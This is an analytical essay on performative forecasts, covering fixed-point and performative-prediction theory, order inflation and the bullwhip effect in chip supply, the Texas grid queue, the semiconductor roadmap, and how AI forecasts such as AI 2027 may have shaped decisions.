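| Fourth | 18.8% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Fifth | 20.6% | 20.6% | 50% |
| Sixth | 19.7% | 20.3% | 0% |

Each revision multiplies the forecast's distance from the fixed point by the size of the response's slope. With a slope of −0.5 or 0.5, the distance halves every time and the forecasts converge on 20%. With a slope of −1.5, the distance grows by half every time until the shortage reaches its minimum of zero, and the forecasts then alternate between 0% and 50%. An analyst who keeps correcting her last error in full will never reach the correct forecast in that market, even though one exists.

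She can find it by correcting less. She forecast 30% and saw 5%, so her forecast was 25 points too high. If she lowers it by 40% of that error, or 10 points, she reaches 20% in one step. Smaller corrections would also get her there, but more slowly.

All this assumes that the market responds in the same way each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner make a similar assumption in their basic model and point out that other researchers have relaxed it. The assumption would often fail in a chip market, since factories that chipmakers build after one warning are still there when the next one comes out. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study by Rothschild that allowed for some of these lasting effects, using a model of farm prices in which this season's plantings affect the next price. In that model, the price settled after a series of shrinking swings if the public forecasts were perfect and the market was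 stable, but it never reached equilibrium if the forecasts were imperfect.

### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948. He defined it as a prophecy that is false at first but prompts behaviour that makes it true. His standard example is a run on a sound bank, in which depositors who believe a rumour that the bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

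*Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) drops the requirement that a self-fulfilling prophecy be false at first, and defines it as "a prediction with its outcome realized due to how it was employed". Employing a prediction means relying on it in some way, whether or not it is published. A self-defeating forecast is one whose predicted outcome fails to occur because of how people used it.

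The two definitions disagree about forecasts that would have come true anyway. Suppose an analyst predicts that chips will run short next year, and they do. In this invented example, the prediction could have come true in at least three ways.

| What happened | Shortage without the forecast? | Merton | King and Mertens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers read the forecast, hoard chips and cause a shortage | No | Self-fulfilling | Self-fulfilling ("transformative") |
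| Buyers hoard and cause a shortage in March, but a factory fire in June would have caused one anyway | Yes | Not self-fulfilling | Self-fulfilling ("operative") |
| A fire causes a shortage in January, before buyers who were ready to hoard can place their orders | Yes | Not self-fulfilling | Not self-fulfilling ("self-securing") |

King and Mertens defend their treatment of the March case by comparing it to a careless bonfire that burns down a forest. The bonfire caused the fire even if lightning would soon have started another. That seems right if the question is who caused the shortage. Merton's narrower definition is more useful for deciding whether publishing the forecast affected whether chips ran short, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to establish what would have happened without the forecast.

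Under these definitions, both markets in the numerical examples allow self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts. In the market where chipmakers add supply, a published forecast of 20% is self-fulfilling, because the shortage would otherwise have been 30%. A published forecast of 30% is self-defeating. In the market where buyers hoard, 20% is again self-fulfilling, but a forecast of 10% is self-defeating, because publishing it raises the shortage to 15%. When people loosely call a market "self-fulfilling", they mean that a higher forecast leads to a higher outcome, which describes the slope of the response function. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, complained of a similar confusion in the literature over the term "reflexive prediction".

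A forecast can also change how people measure an outcome without changing the outcome itself. King and Mertens give the example of software that predicts a high crime rate in a district. The police send more patrols, the patrols record more offences, and the recorded crime rate rises even if people there behave as before. A predicted chip shortage could similarly lead buyers to place duplicate orders, inflating backlogs even though nobody intends to use more chips.

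King and Mertens worry mainly that a self-fulfilling forecast gives no sign of error. In the hoarding market, an analyst who publishes a forecast of a 20% shortage and then sees one that size has good reason to trust her model of the market, although the shortage would have been half as large if she had not published.

### Stable and optimal predictions

The 1954 papers deal with a single public forecast of a price or a vote. A machine-learning model makes many predictions about individuals, and each can affect the person it concerns. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank whose model rates an applicant as high risk. The bank charges the applicant a higher interest rate, and the extra cost may cause the default that the model predicted.

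Juan Perdomo and colleagues set out a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020), which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, two of its authors, later summarised. Their response function is called a distribution map. For each model θ, it gives the data D(θ) that people generate once somebody puts the model to use. Risk(θ, D) is the model's average error on data D. There are then two ways for a model to be the best available:

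- A stable model has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. If θₛ is stable, no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θₛ)).
- An optimal model has the lowest error when every model is judged on the data that its own use would produce. If θₒ is optimal, no other θ has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)).

This distinction doesn't appear in the earlier chip examples because the outcome there is certain once the forecast is published. A fixed-point forecast then has no error, so no other forecast can be more accurate. When outcomes are partly random, the fixed-point forecast and the most accurate forecast can differ a great deal.

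Suppose an analyst publishes a probability p that chips will run short next year, and hoarding in response makes the true probability 0.10 + 0.8p (again with invented numbers). The fixed point is 50%, since 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The table gives her expected Brier score (lower is better) for three forecasts.

| Published probability | True probability after publication | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
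| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The 50% forecast is stable because chips run short in half of the years in which the forecaster publishes it, so the data give her no reason to change it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason. But 50% also gets the worst score of any forecast she could publish, while 0% and 100% tie for the best. Chips run short one year in ten when she publishes 0% and nine years in ten when she publishes 100%, so either forecast is wrong one year in ten.

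Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the difference by splitting a new model's error into two parts: learning, which means predicting well in the world as it is, and steering, which means moving the world to a state that is easier to predict. If the true probability stayed at 50%, switching the published forecast from 50% to 100% would worsen the analyst's expected score from 0.25 to 0.50, so she has learned nothing. But the switch also raises the true probability to 90%, which improves her score from 0.50 to 0.10, and all of the gain comes from steering.

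Steering works only if the forecast influences people. If nobody reads the analyst's forecast, the true probability stays at 10%, and publishing 100% gives her a very poor score of 0.90. This is why Hardt and Mendler-Dünner connect steering to the power of large digital platforms, whose predictions can push many people towards a chosen behaviour. Steering is a temptation for influential forecasters, and that is a problem for any scoring system.

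### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with changing data by retraining their models, much as the analyst in the earlier example kept revising her forecast. Perdomo and colleagues worked out when this leads to a stable model. Their condition uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If the model's parameters change by some distance, the data shift by at most ε times that distance.
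- γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from their best values.
- β measures how much a change in the data can alter the direction and size of the model's next correction.

If ε < γ/β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. For a forecast of a single number, judged by squared error, γ and β are equal and ε is the steepest slope of the response function, ignoring its sign. The condition then holds when this slope is less than 1, which is why a slope of 0.5 converged in the chip example and 1.5 did not.

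The result provides a procedure for finding the fixed point, which the 1954 theorem does not, but it requires the response to be weak as well as continuous. The procedure leads only to a stable model, which may forecast poorly. In the hoarding example above, the slope is 0.8, so an analyst who kept revising her probability to match the observed frequency would end up at 50%, the worst available forecast.

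### What a forecaster would need to know

To solve f = R(f), the analyst must know the response function, which depends on how many readers believe the forecast. Suppose only half of the chipmakers in the first market believe her, so that R(f) = 0.30 − 0.25f. The correct forecast is then 24% instead of 20%, and if she publishes 20%, the shortage is 25%. Palacio-Vera stresses this point and concludes that public forecasters may never find the correct figure even when it exists.

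His own model gives more reason for hope about a market of "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers avoiding a busy road are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. People in the model revise their expectations after each error. If a significant share of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how widely people believe her. If all of them are trackers, a forecaster whom everybody believes can be right in public even where no correct private forecast is possible, and her main obstacle is a lack of credibility. A chip market probably contains both. Buyers who order because rivals are ordering behave like trackers, and a memory maker that doesn't expand because it expects its competitors to expand is a hermit.

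In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to a whole economy under uncertainty. He found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, gets a more positive result by requiring only that forecasts be calibrated. He shows that a forecaster can always meet this requirement, even when the response to her forecasts jumps, as long as the outcome is bounded and she can choose her forecasts partly at random. She does not need to know the response function, because she can learn from the results of earlier forecasts.

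In the example of the government that intervenes above 25%, if the analyst publishes 25% three times out of four and a figure very slightly above 25% the fourth time, the shortage averages 0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 10% = 25%. Her forecasts also average 25%, so a check that treats nearly equal forecasts alike would find nothing wrong. Yet each forecast is wrong, by 5 points when the government stays out and by 15 when it intervenes. The method also needs plenty of data. Perdomo's limit on the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many observations. An analyst who forecasts chip supply once a year can't collect that much data, unlike a hospital that makes thousands of predictions.

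### Several correct forecasts, and harmful ones

Continuity guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be several. In an invented example, buyers ignore any forecast of a shortage up to 10%, and the actual shortage is then 5%. Above 10% they begin to hoard, and each extra percentage point in the forecast adds two points to the shortage, until it levels off at 35% for forecasts of 25% or more. A published forecast of 5%, 15% or 35% would come true.

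The middle one is fragile. An analyst who starts at 14% and keeps revising her forecast to match the last result would publish 13%, 11%, 7% and then 5%. If she starts at 16%, she would publish 17%, 19%, 23%, 31% and then 35%. A two-point difference in her first forecast determines whether the market ends up with a mild shortage or a severe one, and either way her forecasts would be correct from then on. If accuracy is her only aim, she has no reason to prefer 5% to 35%.

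Even when only one forecast is correct, publishing it can do harm. In the market with the response 0.10 + 0.5f, that forecast is 20%, and publishing it doubles the shortage that buyers would have faced if the analyst had published nothing. Perdomo also proves that a perfectly calibrated predictor can have the largest error of any available, as the 50% forecast did. He concludes that matching predictions to outcomes, the only test the writers of the 1950s applied, is too weak a standard.

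Medicine has clearer examples of the harm. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted risk can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and when the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct. They contrast this with models that predict which patients will soon return to hospital. If staff follow up with a high-risk patient and she recovers at home, the prediction was wrong, but it helped the hospital prevent a readmission.

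## How published forecasts change the supply of chips and power

A published forecast can change the supply of chips or electricity only if its readers act on it. Buyers can change their orders within days, but a chipmaker needs years to build a factory, so the same forecast can tighten supply at first and lead to a surplus later. The delays in this table are rough judgements.

| What readers expect | What they do | Effect on supply | Usual delay |
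|---|---|---|---|
| Growing demand | Chipmakers build factories | More chips | Two years or more |
| Scarcity | Buyers book early, order twice and hoard | Late buyers get fewer chips, but the total stays the same at first | Days to weeks |
| High prices | New suppliers enter the market | More chips | Months for packaging, years for wafers |
| A glut | Chipmakers put off building | Fewer chips | Two years or more |

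None of these reactions requires a published forecast. A chipmaker can also respond to actual orders or to what a customer tells it privately. Showing that publication mattered requires evidence that somebody acted on the published figure and would have acted differently without it.

### How an order for 100 becomes an order for 200

Suppose ten buyers each need 100 chips a quarter and their only supplier can make 1,000, so there is no shortage. An analyst then publishes a forecast that the supplier will fill only half its orders.

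1. Each buyer needs 100 chips and expects to receive half of what she orders, so she orders 200.
2. The supplier receives orders for 2,000 chips, makes 1,000 and gives every buyer half. The forecast has come true, although every buyer has the 100 chips she needs.
3. The supplier sees demand at twice its capacity and builds a second factory.
4. When the factory opens, delivery times shorten and buyers go back to ordering 100 each. Half of the supplier's capacity is now idle.

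An honest buyer would lose out. If nine buyers order 200 chips each and the honest buyer orders 100, the supplier can deliver only 1,000 of the 1,900 chips ordered. If it divides them in proportion to the orders, the honest buyer gets about 53.

The analyst would also have no reason to doubt her forecast, because any forecast would come true if buyers believed it. If they expect the supplier to fill a fraction f of their orders, each orders 100/f to receive 100, and the supplier can then fill exactly f.

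If the supplier can make only 900 chips, the orders keep growing. The supplier fills 90% of the first orders, so each buyer orders 111 chips the next time and gets 81% of them. By the seventh round, the supplier fills 48% of orders, although the real shortage is still 10%. In practice, deposits and cancellation penalties would stop the growth sooner.

Longer delivery times can inflate orders even if buyers don't exaggerate their needs. A buyer who uses 10 chips a week and waits 10 weeks for delivery keeps 100 on order. If the wait rises to 20 weeks, she needs 200 on order, so she immediately orders 100 more. When the wait falls back to 10 weeks, she has 100 too many on order, so she cancels them or orders nothing for 10 weeks.

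Ordering the same chips twice requires at least two sellers. A memory buyer can place the same order with SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, then cancel two of the three. Buyers of the 3-nanometre wafers used for AI chips can't do this, because almost all of those wafers came from TSMC in 2026, but they can still ask TSMC for more than they need.

### The bullwhip effect

Inflated orders are one cause of the bullwhip effect, in which orders swing more widely the further a company is from the final customer. Procter & Gamble noticed this with Pampers nappies. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, so shop sales varied little, but distributors' orders varied more, and the company's own orders for materials varied most.

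Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, identify four reasons why orders swing more than sales. Companies forecast demand from the orders they receive, order in batches, stock up when prices are low, and exaggerate their needs when they expect rationing. Researchers running earlier experiments had blamed managers' misjudgements, but Lee and his co-authors argue that rational managers would produce the same swings.

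Forecasting from orders magnifies changes in demand. In an invented example, a shop that keeps four weeks of stock sees its sales rise from 100 to 110 a week. It orders 150, of which 110 replace what it sold and 40 raise its stock. If its wholesaler also keeps four weeks of stock and takes 150 as the new weekly demand, it orders 350 from the factory, of which 150 replace what it sold and 200 raise its stock. A 10% rise in sales has become a 250% rise in orders to the factory.

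Several times in the 1980s, computer makers' orders for memory chips shot up when the industry expected a shortage, although consumption did not. According to Lee and colleagues, customers placed duplicate orders with several suppliers, bought from the first one that could deliver and cancelled the rest. Hewlett-Packard had a similar experience when it rationed its LaserJet III printer. Resellers cancelled many of their orders once the rationing ended, and the surplus stock and unnecessary capacity cost the company millions of dollars.

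Measured effects of this kind can be fairly small. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Huo and Yao, 2019) analysed 1,370 days of transactions between one supplier and 73 stores. When the supplier ran low, stores rushed to build up stocks, which raised the study's measures of the bullwhip effect by 6–19%, so most of the bullwhip effect had other causes. The stores were reacting to scarcity at their own supplier rather than to a published forecast. Stockpiling could also account for a much larger share of the effect for chips, where a missing part can hold up an expensive product.

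### The boom and bust of 2000–01

The network-equipment maker Cisco ran short of memory and optical components in 2000, and kept ordering parts after its customers had stopped buying. Its stock of raw parts rose by more than 300% between the third and fourth quarters, and it eventually wrote off $2.25 billion, according to strategy+business. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that by May 2001 Cisco's sales had fallen 30% and it was cutting 8,500 jobs. Worldwide chip sales fell 32%, from about $204 billion in 2000 to $139 billion in 2001.

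Duplicate orders seem to have misled Cisco about demand. Erica Plambeck, an operations researcher at Stanford who studied the case, told MHL News that Intel and other chipmakers considered bookings data irrelevant because they could not tell duplicates from true demand. She also pointed out that a supplier can overestimate demand by counting the duplicates, then mistake the cancellations for customers lost to slow delivery. Both mistakes encourage it to build too much.

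A published growth figure contributed to the telecom boom of the late 1990s. In 1998 the US Department of Commerce repeated an industry claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is more than 12-fold growth a year. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko calculated that year that traffic was doubling only about once a year. Telecom companies used the higher figure to justify new networks, although investors were so eager to fund them that the companies would probably have built many of them anyway.

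### Nvidia's early bookings

According to the market research firm TrendForce, as reported in udn's *TrendForce：AI 競爭成供應鏈軍備賽 先進封裝、3nm 製程同步緊缺*, Nvidia noticed the first signs of tight AI chip capacity because of its experience and close control of its supply chain. It booked large amounts of advanced wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM before its rivals, along with less well-known inputs such as glass cloth and circuit boards. Google and others also had strong demand but did not secure some key components in time, which limited how many of their own chips they could make.

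If this is right, Nvidia benefited from private information, which was valuable because others lacked it. Had there been a widely believed public forecast of the same shortage, Google would have gone to the same suppliers. But TrendForce gives neither dates nor quantities for the bookings, and people readily credit foresight to the company that got the chips. Nvidia's size may also explain its success, since it was a very large customer that could afford to commit early.

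At first, early booking changes only who gets the chips. It can increase supply later, because firm orders give suppliers a reason to build and customers who miss out look for other suppliers. TrendForce reports that TSMC plans to expand its CoWoS packaging capacity by more than 60% in 2027. The packaging companies SPIL and Amkor have gained work, and customers have become interested in Intel's alternative to CoWoS. TrendForce expects these changes to ease the packaging shortage slightly in 2027.

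Switching suppliers is much slower for wafers. Samsung and Intel lag behind TSMC at 3 nanometres, and designers had settled the manufacturing plans for most of these chips one to three years earlier.

### Offers to pay for memory factories

According to The Standard's *SK Hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms*, Reuters reported in May 2026 that SK Hynix had received offers to pay for its expansion. Reuters cited six unnamed people for the offers to fund production lines and three for the offers to fund lithography machines. One idea under discussion in the industry was for customers to pay 30–40% in advance. SK Hynix was wary, because such deals could tie it to particular buyers and force it to accept lower prices. It also had almost no free capacity to promise.

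As far as the story shows, these customers were responding to orders that memory makers could not fill and to their own private spending plans, not to a published forecast.

Expected demand more visibly affected SK Hynix's own building plans. In June the company brought forward the timeline for its factory complex in Yongin by 12 years and announced spending of 1,100 trillion won (about $710 billion) at three sites over the coming decades, but warned that even this would not meet projected demand for AI memory (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). The $710 billion is a target. In August SK Hynix committed $38.1 billion to new factories, about 5% of that sum (Lilly, 2026, *SK Hynix Bets $38B On New Fabs To Lock In AI Memory*).

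SK Hynix knows its customers' requests, so its projection drew on more than published forecasts. Announcing it could still affect the market, because customers who expect the shortage to continue after the new factories open have more reason to sign long contracts.

By November the industry was discussing the opposite arrangement, in which memory makers would help finance their AI customers. Hsiao (2026), in *South Korean chipmakers face financing dilemma behind AI memory demand*, notes that this would protect future orders but expose the chipmakers to their customers' investment risks. This financing would also make orders weaker evidence of demand, because a supplier would be funding some of the purchases that justify its factories.

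### Why TSMC built slowly

TSMC was slow to build despite forecasts of strong demand. Its capital spending fell from about $36 billion in 2022 to about $30 billion in each of the next two years, before rising again in 2025. In July 2023, TSMC itself had predicted that its revenue from AI server processors would grow by nearly 50% a year for five years. It held back partly because phone and computer sales were weak, which left it with spare capacity on other lines.

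Another was probably fear of a glut. Ben Bajarin, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told Tom's Hardware that chip companies worry about being left with capacity they can't use in seven or eight years. Cohen, Ho and colleagues estimated the strength of such caution at a company that makes chip-manufacturing equipment in *Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*. The company started work on expected orders so late that it must have considered a cancelled order about twice as costly as a late delivery, and holding unsold goods about three times as costly.

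A chipmaker with a similar attitude would build too little most of the time. Suppose a unit of idle capacity costs it twice as much as a unit of missed sales. An extra unit of capacity is worth building only if the chance that customers will need it, p, satisfies p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2, or p > 2/3. If demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 100,000 to 200,000 wafers, the chipmaker builds for about 133,000 and runs short two times out of three, even if its forecast of the probabilities is perfectly accurate.

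In this example, raising the bottom of the range by 50,000 wafers increases planned capacity by 33,000, while raising the top by the same amount increases it by 17,000. An analyst who publishes a higher upper estimate therefore has less influence than a customer who guarantees a minimum purchase. This may be why memory makers wanted binding contracts and prepayments even though there were already many bullish forecasts.

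Suppliers also have good reason to distrust the forecasts that customers give them in private. Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues (2004) compared one buyer's forecasts with its actual equipment purchases in *An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain*. They found that suppliers gave worse service to buyers with unreliable forecasts, and that buyers sent more inflated forecasts to suppliers with a history of poor service, so each side had more reason to distrust the other.

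TSMC seems to have eventually increased its investment because of actual orders and private checks. C.C. Wei told investors in January 2026 that he was nervous about the size of the investment. He had spent several months asking TSMC's customers, and the cloud companies that buy from them, whether the demand was real.

### The Texas grid queue

Published numbers had a clearer effect on electricity in Texas. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that carries about 90% of the state's electric load. In April 2026 it published a preliminary forecast that peak demand would more than quadruple by 2032. According to KRGV's *Texas grid operator forecasts massive growth in demand*, a new state law required ERCOT to include projects that utilities expected to connect, and its chief executive, Pablo Vegas, immediately said he thought the figure was too high.

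| Texas grid, 2026 | Gigawatts |
|---|---|
| Record peak demand, as of April | 85.5 |
| ERCOT's April forecast of peak demand in 2032 | 368 |
| Requests to connect in April | 410 |
| Requests to connect in August | 474 |
| Projects ERCOT conditionally placed in its top tier in September | 66 |
| Projects in its second tier | 128 |
| Projects it excluded from its first group study | 302 |

Many of the requests were speculative, since a developer who needs one site can apply for several, much as a chip buyer orders from several suppliers. According to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), most large projects had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt by 24 July for a place in ERCOT's first group study. That is $50 million for a gigawatt, or about 0.1% of the $50 billion or more that Huang has said a gigawatt AI data centre costs. ERCOT excluded about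 60% of the capacity it sorted in September, though some of the excluded projects may have been serious.

Rigzone's *ERCOT Sees Demand More Than Quadrupling Current Peak* reports that ERCOT said its April forecast would inform transmission planning but did not predict what developers would build. But Ed Hirs, an energy economist at the University of Houston, told Texas Public Radio that by publishing the forecast, ERCOT was signalling a need for huge investment in the grid (*ERCOT says state's energy demand is growing*, 2026). Such a signal could lead to more supply.

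The first major response instead held supply back. In late July ERCOT warned lawmakers that growing demand could make the grid less reliable unless the mix of power plants changed (Webb, 2026, *Texas power demand could double with data center surge*). On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre in the connection process. ERCOT paused the group study and stopped approving grid power for new data centres of 75 megawatts or more. The research company BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of demand and cost developers up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*). *Texas Large Loads*, in The National Law Review, reports no public sign by 28 November that the pause had ended.

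*Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026) compares the 474 gigawatts of requests with the record peak but does not cite the forecast for 2032. The published size of the queue therefore seems to have mattered more than the forecast, although the forecast was based on many of the same projects. Abbott also had other reasons, including that some data centres had failed to answer a state survey about their water and power use, so he might have ordered an audit even if the queue had been half as long.

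Of the four AI cases, this one gives the best evidence that publication had an effect, because a decision-maker quoted a public number when he acted on it. The effect on AI compute may be smaller than the headline figures suggest, because the pause exempts projects under construction that already had approval and data centres that generate their own power without connecting to the grid (Houston Public Media, *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). Some developers could therefore switch to their own generators. The pause could also change ERCOT's next long-term forecast (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026). If demand in 2032 falls far short of 368 gigawatts, it will be hard to say how much of the gap the pause caused, since ERCOT doubted the figure from the start.

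### Moore's law and the semiconductor roadmap

Moore's law is the strongest candidate for a self-fulfilling technical forecast. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip had roughly doubled every year. He predicted that it would grow from about 50 to 65,000 by 1975. In 1975 he changed the forecast to a doubling about every two years.

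The US Semiconductor Industry Association turned the trend into a detailed plan. It published its first technology roadmap after a workshop in 1992, and chip companies from Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined the effort later in the decade. The roadmap covered about the next 15 years. It gave dates for each new generation of chips, listed what lithography, materials and testing would need to achieve by then, and marked in red the problems that nobody knew how to solve.

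Shared dates help because a new generation of chips needs many inputs at once. A company that develops a light-sensitive coating for smaller circuits earns nothing from it if the lithography machine arrives five years late. Each supplier therefore does best to be ready in 2001 if it expects the others to be ready then, and to wait if it expects them to be late. Either expectation would prove correct, so there are two fixed points, and a trusted roadmap can steer the industry towards the earlier one.

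Moore said in the 1990s that his law had become more or less self-fulfilling, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep pace with it. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie made a similar argument in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

On the rival view, the roadmap recorded a trend that economics had already set. Moore's 1965 article explained the trend by cost. At any time, a certain number of components per chip makes each component cheapest, and better manufacturing keeps raising that number. A company that makes smaller components can undersell its rivals, with or without a roadmap. The trend was also decades old when the first roadmap appeared. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues found that a steady exponential fall in cost described many of 62 technologies quite well, including chemicals and energy technologies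 that had no comparable roadmap.

The roadmap's own dates do not fit a simple self-fulfilling story. Successive editions kept moving the 130-nanometre generation forward:

| Edition | Year given for 130-nanometre chips |
|---|---|
| 1994 | 2004 |
| 1997 | 2003 |
| 1999 | 2002 |
| 2001 | 2001 |

The 1994 date was three years too late. Companies may have treated it as a deadline to beat, so that the roadmap sped them up and made its own date wrong. Or competition and the boom in personal computers may have set the pace, with the roadmap lagging behind. The dates alone fit either explanation.

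Publishing a forecast was not enough to make it come true when physics or costs were unfavourable. The 2001 edition projected clock speeds of almost 29 gigahertz by 2016, but processors stayed below about 5 gigahertz because faster ones would have overheated. Later editions expected factories to adopt larger, 450-millimetre wafers around 2012. The industry abandoned the change, partly because equipment makers did not expect to recover the cost of developing new machines.

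Better evidence would come from cases where an edition of the roadmap moved a date for reasons unrelated to cost or demand, such as a compromise between committees. If equipment makers then moved their research spending to match, the roadmap would have caused the change. Another test would compare technologies on the roadmap with equally profitable ones that it left out. Coordination should also have brought different suppliers' readiness dates closer together after 1992. If economics alone set the pace, none of these differences should appear. No known study has run all three tests.

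The end of the international roadmap in 2016 is an imperfect test of whether chip progress depended on it. TSMC went on to introduce new generations every two to three years, but a successor roadmap appeared almost at once. By then only four companies, TSMC, Samsung, Intel and GlobalFoundries, were still competing at the leading edge, and a group that small can coordinate privately with its suppliers. The roadmap therefore seems likely to have affected when suppliers were ready more than whether chips kept improving, though this is unproven.

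Individual customers now set some of the targets for AI hardware. Nvidia wants the latest generation of HBM to transfer about 11 gigabits per second through each connection, which memory makers struggle to achieve without discarding too many chips. Chiam and colleagues reported in March 2026 that SK Hynix and Samsung were closer to meeting this target than Micron. Because Nvidia can back its targets with orders worth billions of dollars, suppliers have a reason to meet them even if they don't believe its forecasts.

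## How published forecasts change AI development and policy

When a forecast affects the chip market, the effect eventually shows up in orders and factories. Effects on laboratories and governments are harder to trace, because executives and ministers seldom name the forecast that made them change their plans. People may read a forecast (attention), say they accept it (stated belief), or act differently because of it (a changed decision). Powerful AI may then come earlier or later, or more or less safely, as a result (a changed outcome). Most of the evidence about AI forecasts concerns attention and stated belief.

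### Three influential works

AI 2027 got a lot of attention. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland says the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) say millions of people have read it, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance was one of them.

Some people read the scenario without believing it, or believed it without acting on it. On his podcast, Interesting Times, the columnist Ross Douthat told Kokotajlo that it gave him about two hours of dark thoughts before his job and children let him set it aside. Vance told Douthat in May 2025 that he had read it. Asked whether the US government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. He was still uneasy in September 2026, when he spoke of a "spiritual dark energy" around some uses of AI,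 according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). His administration continued to favour deregulation and more data centres.

The best evidence that AI 2027 changed decisions is Lifland's impression that it has drawn people into AI safety work, though he gives no numbers. The team offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, but was disappointed by the response from other forecasters. Kokotajlo says in jasmi.news' *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)* that only about 15 people entered the contest, mostly with poor work.

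Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" made a more political argument, urging the United States to reach AGI before China. Ivanka Trump recommended it publicly in September 2024. Two months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to reach AGI first. The proposal resembles the government project Aschenbrenner had predicted, but the commission's job is to monitor China, so it could easily have reached the idea without him.

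The essays had a clearer effect on investors. Aschenbrenner started a fund, also called Situational Awareness, to bet on companies that would gain if he was right. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the fund managed over $1.5 billion and had returned 47% after fees in the first half of the year. His forecast probably led investors to put money in the fund. The effect on AI itself was probably small, because the fund was worth little more than 1% of the $111 billion that Nvidia earned from AI compute in nine months of 2025, and buying existing shares gives a company no new cash. But Aschenbrenner now profits when other people adopt his view, which is a reason to read his later forecasts with some care.

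*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, predicts that if one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project. They might use cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres, and this threat leads each state to hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argue that it already exists. They write that it needs no long treaty negotiations, only that "states collectively recognize their strategic situation".

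Critics read that line as an attempt to bring about the order that the paper predicts. They seem to be right, since a threat deters only a government that believes it, and the paper could help create that belief. Publication could also make the threat less credible, because a government that expects sabotage can disperse its data centres or put them underground. Nobody has shown that any government changed its plans because of the paper.

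### The argument that early dates speed up AI

Critics of AI 2027 worry that publishing an early date for powerful AI makes it arrive sooner. For that to happen, four things must be true:

1. People able to speed up AI believe the forecast.
2. They respond by racing rather than by taking more care.
3. They would not have raced anyway.
4. The extra speed outweighs any caution that the forecast also produces.

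Kokotajlo told jasmi.news in 2025 that this worry kept him up at night "a bit". He said companies might use AI 2027 in their pitches to investors, and might cite China or a careless rival as a reason to cut corners on safety. In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events they describe never happen. Their denial is about their motives, so it doesn't address how readers might respond.

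Some very powerful people read AI 2027, which is evidence that publishing it changed beliefs. Readers who took the title at face value also came away with a more extreme view than the typical author's. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The objection is that the people best placed to speed up AI already held this view, so the forecast could not have converted them. Kokotajlo calls it an open secret that many employees of AI companies expect something like AI 2027.

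The best evidence that people respond to forecasts by racing to build AGI comes from older warnings about AI. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. Yudkowsky had spent about two decades warning that superintelligence could kill everyone. According to Altman, he got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. If that is even partly true, warnings about AI have already changed decisions and probably outcomes. However, Altman may have been partly teasing a critic, and Yudkowsky's influence came from arguing that AGI was possible and important rather than from predicting when it would arrive.

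Vance's answer about China also points towards racing, but other readers of AI 2027 took up safety work. The same forecast can produce either response, depending on whether the reader thinks a rival would stop too.

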